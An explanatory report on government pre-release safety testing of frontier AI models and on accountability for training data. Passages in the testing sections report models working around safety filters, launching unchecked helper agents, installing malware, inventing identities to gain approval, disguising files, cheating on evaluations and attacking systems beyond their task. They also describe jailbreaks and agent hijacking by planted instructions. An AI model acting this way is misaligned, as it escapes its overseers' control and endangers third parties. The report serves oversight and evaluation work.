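# Government safety review of frontier AI models before release, and accountability for their data

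## Frontier models, their data and the points at which both can be checked

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) define the frontier by what models can do. They set no threshold of size or computing power because the boundary moves as the technology advances.

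Government bodies in several countries now examine frontier models before the developers make them generally available. This pre-release review rests mostly on agreements with the developers. Testers give the model tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and judge from its responses whether it could help someone do serious harm. Separate laws and proposals cover the data a model learns from and the data that people and programs give it once it is running. Data shapes what a model can do, but testers who see only the model's answers do not see the data. How the two kinds of check relate depends on how developers build a model and when outsiders could examine the model or its data.

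### From raw data to general release

Developers begin by collecting text, images, code and other material, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates, filter out some of what they do not want the model to learn, and put the rest into a uniform format. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes this work as labour-intensive and the filtering as imperfect, because filters make mistakes at such a scale and whether a passage is harmful often depends on context.

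Developers often publish a "system card" with a new model, describing how they trained and tested it. One example is the *System Card* (2026) from the US company Anthropic for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text generated by other models) as training sources. Anthropic's own web crawler gathers the public pages and, by the company's account, follows website owners' instructions and does not access password-protected pages. The model's knowledge runs to June 2026 and the card appeared on 1 September, so the model was released at most about three months after the date of its newest knowledge.

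In the next stage, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples. For text, its task is typically to predict the next fragment. Each time it makes an error, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units influence one another. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little training in how to behave as an assistant.

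Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and receives a reward for the better ones. Sometimes people grade the answers by rating them or choosing between them; Anthropic hires crowd workers for this through outside platforms. When a task's result can be checked, as in mathematics or programming, software can grade the answers. Developers usually alternate between this training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

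Training data includes the examples, ratings and graded tasks used in post-training, as well as web pages. The *International AI Safety Report* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computing power at the time of use. Small amounts of post-training data can matter, since some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model.

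Developers then add safeguards, namely refusal training, filters and account controls, to keep a model from giving dangerous help. Refusal training changes the model's weights, but filters and account controls do not, so a developer can offer the same model at two levels of protection. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights. Fable is for everyone and has filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those filters for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. When Anthropic introduced this arrangement in June 2026, an older and weaker model took over the conversation whenever a filter blocked a request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. The company kept the same split for its November models, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude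 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains.

A developer's staff may use a model well before the public hears of it, and this internal deployment can go wrong. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks and, in very rare cases, launching helper agents with their permission checks switched off. These were fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The *International AI Safety Report* lists internal use among the things outsiders know least about. A review that starts a few weeks before public release may come after staff have been using the model for real work for some time.

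Some models go only to selected partners, at least at first. In April 2026 Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview only with partners working on cyber defence, because it judged the increase in capability too large for general release. About 150 organisations received it, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). Anthropic first released the model's successor, Mythos 5, through the same programme, in collaboration with the US government.

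General release is when any customer can use the model, through an app or an interface that connects it to other companies' software. Developers continue to fine-tune models after release, adjust the filters and connect the models to databases of recent facts.

### Open and closed weights

Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests to the model there. If the model is open-weight, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

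Publishing a model's weights lets researchers study it closely, smaller companies adapt it at a fraction of the cost of building their own, and a hospital or law firm run it without sending confidential records to anyone else. But developers usually publish only the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that most models people call "open source" come without their training data or training code. Someone who downloads one therefore has the finished model but may not know what it was trained on or how.

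An open release is also permanent. A hosting site can take a model down, which stops casual users, but copies remain on private machines and anyone who has one can post it again. The developer of a closed model can fix a dangerous flaw for all its customers at once or switch the model off, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it. The weights do not include the filters that ran on the developer's servers, and users can undo refusal training with some further training. A useful test of an open-weight model therefore has to include versions that the testers have tampered with. OpenAI did this for its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025 and reported that even the tampered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

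The choice of training data therefore matters especially for open models. A model that never learned something dangerous is harder to misuse than one that learned it and was then trained to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a result in which removing harmful examples from the training data was ten times more effective at preventing hostile fine-tuning than adding defences afterwards, though it may also have weakened useful abilities. Irreversibility is also a reason to test early. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that where harm could be widespread and hard to undo, tests for dangerous capabilities should take place before deployment, with the thresholds for action set in advance.

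The difference between open and closed models holds only as long as developers keep closed weights secure. A thief who copied them would have the model without its filters, and the developer could not get it back. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of such a theft.

### Four points at which someone could check

An outside checker could look at four points in this process:

- At the data, a checker sees the material itself, where it came from, and what the developer removed or added.
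- At the training run, a checker sees which data actually went in, how much computing power the run used, what the grading rewarded, and how the model changed along the way.
- At the finished model, a checker sees how it responds to test questions and tasks and, with access to the weights, something of its inner workings.
- At the model in use, a checker sees what people and programs really give it, what it does in response, and how well the safeguards hold.

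Outsiders have far better access to some of these points than to others. For the data, the public mostly has the developer's description. The entry on web crawling in Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 says that the company used a crawler, names it, and explains how it treats websites. This is useful, but outsiders would need records or the data themselves to confirm it. The *International AI Safety Report* finds disclosure about training data limited and inconsistent across the industry, and accepts that trade secrets justify withholding some information. The training run is no easier to inspect. The developer of a closed model also holds the logs of its use, while an open-weight model running on private machines may have no logs at all.

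Governments have concentrated their checks on the finished model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the nonprofit AI evaluator METR and Frontier Design all tested Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Even at this stage, it matters which version the testers had. Developers save snapshots of a model during training and often keep a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards. Testing that version indicates what the model could do if every safeguard failed, while testing the public version shows what an ordinary customer could get out of it. Anthropic has outside evaluators test versions trained against harmful behaviour, versions without that training, or both, though it runs most of its evaluations in-house.

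A check at one point may also depend on a check at another. An inspector who finds nothing wrong with a dataset learns little about the model without also knowing that the training run used that dataset and no other. Similarly, a test result applies to the version of the model that the testers had at the time.

### How governments came to test models

Government testing of frontier models goes back to the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the chair's summary (UK Government, 2023), a number of countries and the leading developers agreed on "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. A companion statement, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), called for tests before and after deployment, focused on harmful capabilities in areas such as national security. It does not mention training data.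 The UK also launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, at the summit.

Two days before the summit opened, President Biden had issued Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023). It directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most powerful models to report on their training activities and the security of those activities, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The companies did not have to wait for permission to proceed. Until the department set its own criteria, the reporting requirement applied to any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

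The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after the order, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST, the department's standards agency and the institute's home, announced them on 29 August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Under the agreements, the institute would get access to major new models before and after public release, do joint research on evaluation with the companies, and give them feedback on possible safety improvements.

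President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms. A new order three days later, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), instructed officials to review all agency actions taken under the old one and to suspend or rescind any that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. Testing continued at the institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place until the companies renegotiated them in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

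The growth of cyber capability in 2026 brought compulsory review back into discussion. In early May, a month after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, Tom's Hardware relayed reports that Mythos had prompted the Trump administration to consider mandatory review before release. Executive Order 14409 later set up a voluntary scheme instead. The models kept improving, and Help Net Security reported that in November Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in a test Anthropic had designed.

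That figure also shows why interpreting a test can require knowing what the model was trained on. The vulnerabilities were already public, so without that knowledge it is hard to tell how much of the score came from memory rather than from working them out. Memory is unlikely to explain the whole score, because an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches of Firefox itself.

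Governments are less prepared to check a model's data than to test the model itself. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements in the category that covers data governance, supply-chain security and open-source models. Testing also requires less of developers than data-level accountability would, since they would then have to record, disclose and prove what data went into a model, and answer for it. The central question is therefore whether testing a finished model can replace verifying its data or only add to it.

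## What a pre-release safety review is and how one is run

In a pre-release review, a government body, or someone acting for it, examines a model before the developer makes it generally available. This overlaps with other kinds of oversight, such as licensing, under which a developer may not release a model until an authority agrees. AISI neither approves nor bans models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes two 2026 proposals from developers that differ on this power. OpenAI proposed an evaluator that could not block a release. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Testers could run the same tests under either proposal.

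An audit of a company examines the organisation and how it uses and controls its own models, so auditors need access to its staff, internal systems and documents. Developers also test their own models, and Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* finds that much of the testing still happens inside the companies. Monitoring after release examines what people do with a model. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 cover the periods before and after release, like the US agreements of 2024.

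### From agreement to decision

A review begins with an agreement on which model the testers will get and what they will look for. In 2024 AISI wrote that it had focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. The tests mostly concern national security, where a government may know things a company does not. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists cyber, chemical and biological capabilities among those that CAISI evaluates.

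The developer then chooses whether to provide access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 before launching it in September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

Testers need a secure place to work, because a model that can attack a simulated network may also be able to attack a real one. In one cyber evaluation, AISI gave AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) internet access to match what a human attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people and systems outside the test. AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes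 the changes AISI made before resuming most of those evaluations around the end of September. AISI tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them.

The testers report their findings to the developer, who can then repair weaknesses. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. OpenAI gives an example from CAISI's work in July 2025 on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. CAISI's team had early access, which helped it understand how the system worked, but it found the flaws later by attacking the released version, so only the early part of its work was a pre-release review. The team found two security flaws but at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which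 an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer that the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI describes a rapid exchange with the testers to resolve such flaws.

Finally, under the UK's voluntary arrangements, the developer decides whether to release the model. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes AISI's findings as helping companies take account of risk in their decisions. Government testers sometimes publish their results. For example, AISI and its US counterpart published a joint pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024.

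### Levels of access

What testers can find out depends on what the developer lets them see and for how long. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to the model into three levels. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the outputs. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal numbers, and white-box access gives them full access to the model, including the ability to train it further. Testers may also receive special versions of the model and documents about it.

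| What the developer provides | What it lets testers do |
|---|---|
| Outputs of the version meant for the public | Look for dangerous answers and for ways round the safeguards |
| Outputs of a version with safeguards reduced or removed | Estimate what the model could do if the safeguards failed |
| Reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers | Tell a refusal or a weak attempt from a real limit, and spot dangerous reasoning |
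| Some internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next word | Measure abilities more precisely from the same number of trials |
| Full access to the model's internals, with permission to fine-tune | Attack the model more thoroughly and bring out hidden abilities |
| Internal documents on training data, safeguards and the developer's own tests | Interpret results, find blind spots and check the developer's safety claims |

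CAISI often receives model versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Edwards. Deeper access is rarer, partly because it carries risks for the developer. Charnock and colleagues note that a dishonest tester could use an unprotected model to plan a cyberattack, or infer a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words. They think developers can manage most of these risks, for instance by letting testers work on the model's internals through a controlled interface without giving them the weights.

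Testers also need secrecy, since a developer who saw the test questions could train a model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial that protected both sides' secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents outsiders cannot read. Both parties first approved the code to be run. The encrypted test questions and model weights then went into the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools need to become more efficient and less laborious before testers can rely on them at scale.

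Lack of time also limits testing. AISI and another outside evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time lets testers design tests for the particular model, fix faulty ones and repeat those with unclear results.

Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators more access when the stakes are higher. Access to outputs and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while full access would suit a model whose release depends on the result. They add that outside evaluators often cannot verify the information developers give them.

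### Testing what a model can do

Capability tests measure what a model can do without its safeguards. Testers usually switch these off because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. In cybersecurity, the most realistic tests use a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into.

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimated that they would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI had limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.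 Performance was still rising at that point, so a higher limit would probably have produced a better score.

AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, its hardest so far, which took five months to design, build and secure. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as a simulation of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows account systems for its corporate, management and research networks. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, software that guards individual machines, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted route for an attacker to find.

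The models started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login for it. Their goal was to recover the scrambled version of the research network's main administrator password that Windows stores, and so gain control of the network's systems. AISI gave them no information beyond this goal.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which AISI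 had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. All three models were already on the market when it published the results on 1 December. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that the results support OpenAI's earlier rating of both Astra models as "critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its framework.

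The Jakarta Post reports that AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling". A success proves that a model has an ability, and better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve on that result. A failure is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, and AISI accepts that even GPT-5.6 Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up.

Still, this is a lower bound on capability under the test's conditions, some of which favoured the models. There were no human defenders, one Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A network configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, stresses the difference between breaking into a network and starting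 inside it. AISI plans to test both in the next version.

The NCSC therefore warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But it also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC considered it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

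### Testing safeguards and behaviour

Zero Energy does not show what an ordinary customer could get out of the Astra models, because AISI ran them without their safeguards. To find that out, testers leave the safeguards on and try to defeat them. They look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or arranging requests that get round a model's protections. Above all, they look for a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of request.

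Testers can measure how long it takes to get past a model's safeguards. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, states that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. Such figures can go out of date when attackers get better tools. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

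Behaviour tests examine what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to do harm. A model that refuses every dangerous request could still exceed its instructions while working on a legitimate task, so testers give it ordinary work in a simulated setting that contains an opportunity to misbehave. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often in such simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI has also run behaviour tests before a model's release, including on an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 in its November 2025 alignment study.

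Bad behaviour can also appear in a test of something else. Eastern Eye describes an AISI exercise in which a Mythos model, without being told to, tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to look harmless. Researchers stopped it after about an hour. Behaviour is the hardest of these to test, partly because a model may act differently when it can tell it is being tested.

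### AISI's guidance on gaps in evaluation

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices, including testing and oversight, that developers and governments use to manage risk. Risks now emerge earlier, during development, before a review timed for public release has begun. AISI wants to develop new technical practices and controls with the companies. It does not seek to make these practices and controls compulsory, though they could later inform formal standards.

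Evaluators usually cap the computing power a model may use in a test. Other AISI work in 2026 found that raising the cap changes both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer can score well without the skill the test was meant to measure, so testers need to check the records of what it did as well as its score.

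Building tests is also slow. After the Astra models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, AISI warned that models may soon be able to solve new ranges before it finishes building them.

### What passing a test means

Suppose that testers send a model 10,000 dangerous requests and its safeguards stop every one. Let *p* be the true share of such requests that would get through. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

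(1 − *p*)^10,000.

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. In general, after *n* trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 allows up to 300,000 failures a day. Most requests to a public model are harmless, so the relevant number is smaller. If one request in a thousand resembled those in the test, the limit would be 300 failures a day. To lower the limit on the failure rate to one in a billion dangerous requests by testing alone, testers would need about three billion trials with no failures.

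The calculation also assumes independent trials and accurate grading, which real tests often lack. A hundred rewordings of each of a hundred questions are not 10,000 independent trials, because a model that handles one wording correctly will probably handle the next. If the grading misses half of the dangerous answers, the true limit is twice as high.

Above all, the limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Attackers choose their requests deliberately, changing them until one works and then reusing and sharing it. According to Business Standard, Anthropic researchers made a related point in November 2026, arguing that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, where a user can gradually change the context over a long conversation.

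By the same arithmetic, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve trials on Zero Energy mean, with 95% confidence, that its true success rate under those conditions is at least about 78%. So a dozen trials are enough to establish a dangerous ability, but ruling out rare failures of a safeguard takes more than 10,000.

### Hard cases for the definition

If a developer trains a model further after the review, the government has not examined the version it releases, and the difference can matter. A newer snapshot of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, against three of ten for the version AISI had tested first, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. This alone is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. But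 the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, in three of ten attempts. Charnock and colleagues suggest that lighter testing may be enough for a minor update, but it can be hard to know whether an update is minor before testing it.

A review shortly before public release still counts as a pre-release review, but staff may have been using the model long before then, and some of the danger has already arisen. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists internal misuse, theft and harmful actions by autonomous systems among the risks that precede public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's own safety reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before public release.

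GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving independent evaluators access much like an employee's during this earlier period. They would examine how the developer monitors its internal agents and what it allows them to do, and publish reports at least quarterly. This would be closer to a continuous audit of the company than to a review of one model.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any government can test the model without the developer's permission. But this testing happens after release, when the copies can no longer be recalled. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability. The NCSC expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. Reviews of closed models can therefore give governments some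 warning of what anyone will soon be able to download.

When a company builds a new product on a reviewed model, the earlier results still hold for the unchanged model but do not cover the software around it. The company may connect the model to a web browser, a customer database or a payment system, each of which gives attackers new ways in. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent relied on flaws in the surrounding software that tests of the model alone would probably have missed.

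## The government bodies that test models

Neither the American centre, CAISI, nor the British institute, AISI, can require developers to hand over a model or stop its release, whereas the EU's AI Office and China's regulators enforce binding rules. The American and British bodies differ considerably in their funding, what they publish and their dealings with political leaders.

### The American centre

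No statute created the American centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, he complained that others had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Following that order, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

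NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, which have hardly changed since June 2025. They include unclassified evaluations of national security risks, above all in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and checks of foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour. CAISSI must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it defends the interests abroad of the American companies whose models it tests.

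CAISI's agreements with developers determine what it may see. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were memoranda of understanding with no legal force, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Both agreements continue under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

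The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That total also includes assessments made after release. The agreements allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from elsewhere in government can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of national security experts that the centre convenes. The centre cannot order a developer to do anything under these arrangements, and NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements".

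### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Published figures for the centre's budget differ because some include a loan. Congress provided "up to" $10 million for fiscal year 2026, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. The think tank IFP counts about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan that the centre received from the federal Technology Modernization Fund across fiscal years 2025 and 2026. That period ended on 30 September, so $10 million is the better guide to the centre's regular income.

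Either sum is small for the work. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and $10 million for fewer than 30, with nothing left for computing power or contractors. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and that a centre able to do everything the administration has asked would need up to $84 million. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, which IFP cites as a sign of how thin federal capacity was.

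The centre's budget may grow. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 included $27 million for it, though officials prepared the request before Mythos Preview appeared. A bipartisan bill, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. At a congressional hearing, the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, said the centre needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed at the hearing that the centre could use more money, because the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector.

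### Lost directors and missing reports

The centre lost two directors in 2026. The White House had Collin Burns removed within days of his appointment in April after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has been acting director since. When Raman took over, the Commerce Department had not explained Fall's departure or said when a permanent director would be appointed, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*

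According to AP's November 2026 investigation *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August. The centre still publishes some material. NIST has a CAISSI draft out for comment until February 2027 on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user. The latest model assessment on CAISSI's page covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the centre evaluated in April, is also open-weight. The public therefore learns more about models that anyone can already download than about unreleased American models that only government testers and a few others have seen.

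### The NSA and the White House

CAISSI is no longer the only American body with a say over frontier models, and it does not make the final decision on cyber risk. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, applies to "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, sets that threshold and decides which models meet it.

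CAISSI formally answers to the Commerce Department through NIST, but the White House has been taking a larger role. In about April 2026, Lutnick invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre, according to a report by The Information that CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarises. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. AP gave a looser account the following month, in which two former officials said the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices.

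The Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Cairncross, coordinates national cybersecurity policy. It has also intervened in decisions about which other bodies may test American models, as AISI learned in September.

### The British institute

AISI also has no statutory basis. It developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to DSIT's 2025–26 annual report, AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major developers. DSIT says AISI has over 100 technical staff.

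AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year. AP puts CAISSI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget. Counting the American loan would raise the ratio to between one-sixth and one-fifth. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the November 2026 Budget added £500 million to cover frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, among other purposes. The £500 million is therefore not AISI's new budget.

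AISI shares much of what it learns only with the developers. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how its red team, led by the computer scientist Xander Davies, got one model to give a recipe for a lethal mixture, with a list of materials and equipment. The newspaper agreed not to name the model for safety reasons. The team also got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

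The government sometimes also keeps secret which models AISI has tested. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers do disclose AISI's access when they choose to. In June one told the House of Lords that AISI had been among a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

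AISI answers to ministers and has direct access to the prime minister through its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Parliament has found it harder to reach. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director, committee chair Byrne (2026) complained that a July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that AISI had then offered a date during a recess, when members would be away.

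### Plans to legislate in Britain

British governments have talked for some years about giving frontier AI testing a legal basis. Citing media reports, the Tony Blair Institute described an early plan to make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, somewhat more independent of ministers. The promised bill had still not appeared by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a private member's bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, but such bills rarely become law and this one lacked government support.

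The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". The concrete proposals were amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with protecting essential services and was already before Parliament. The amendments concern reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

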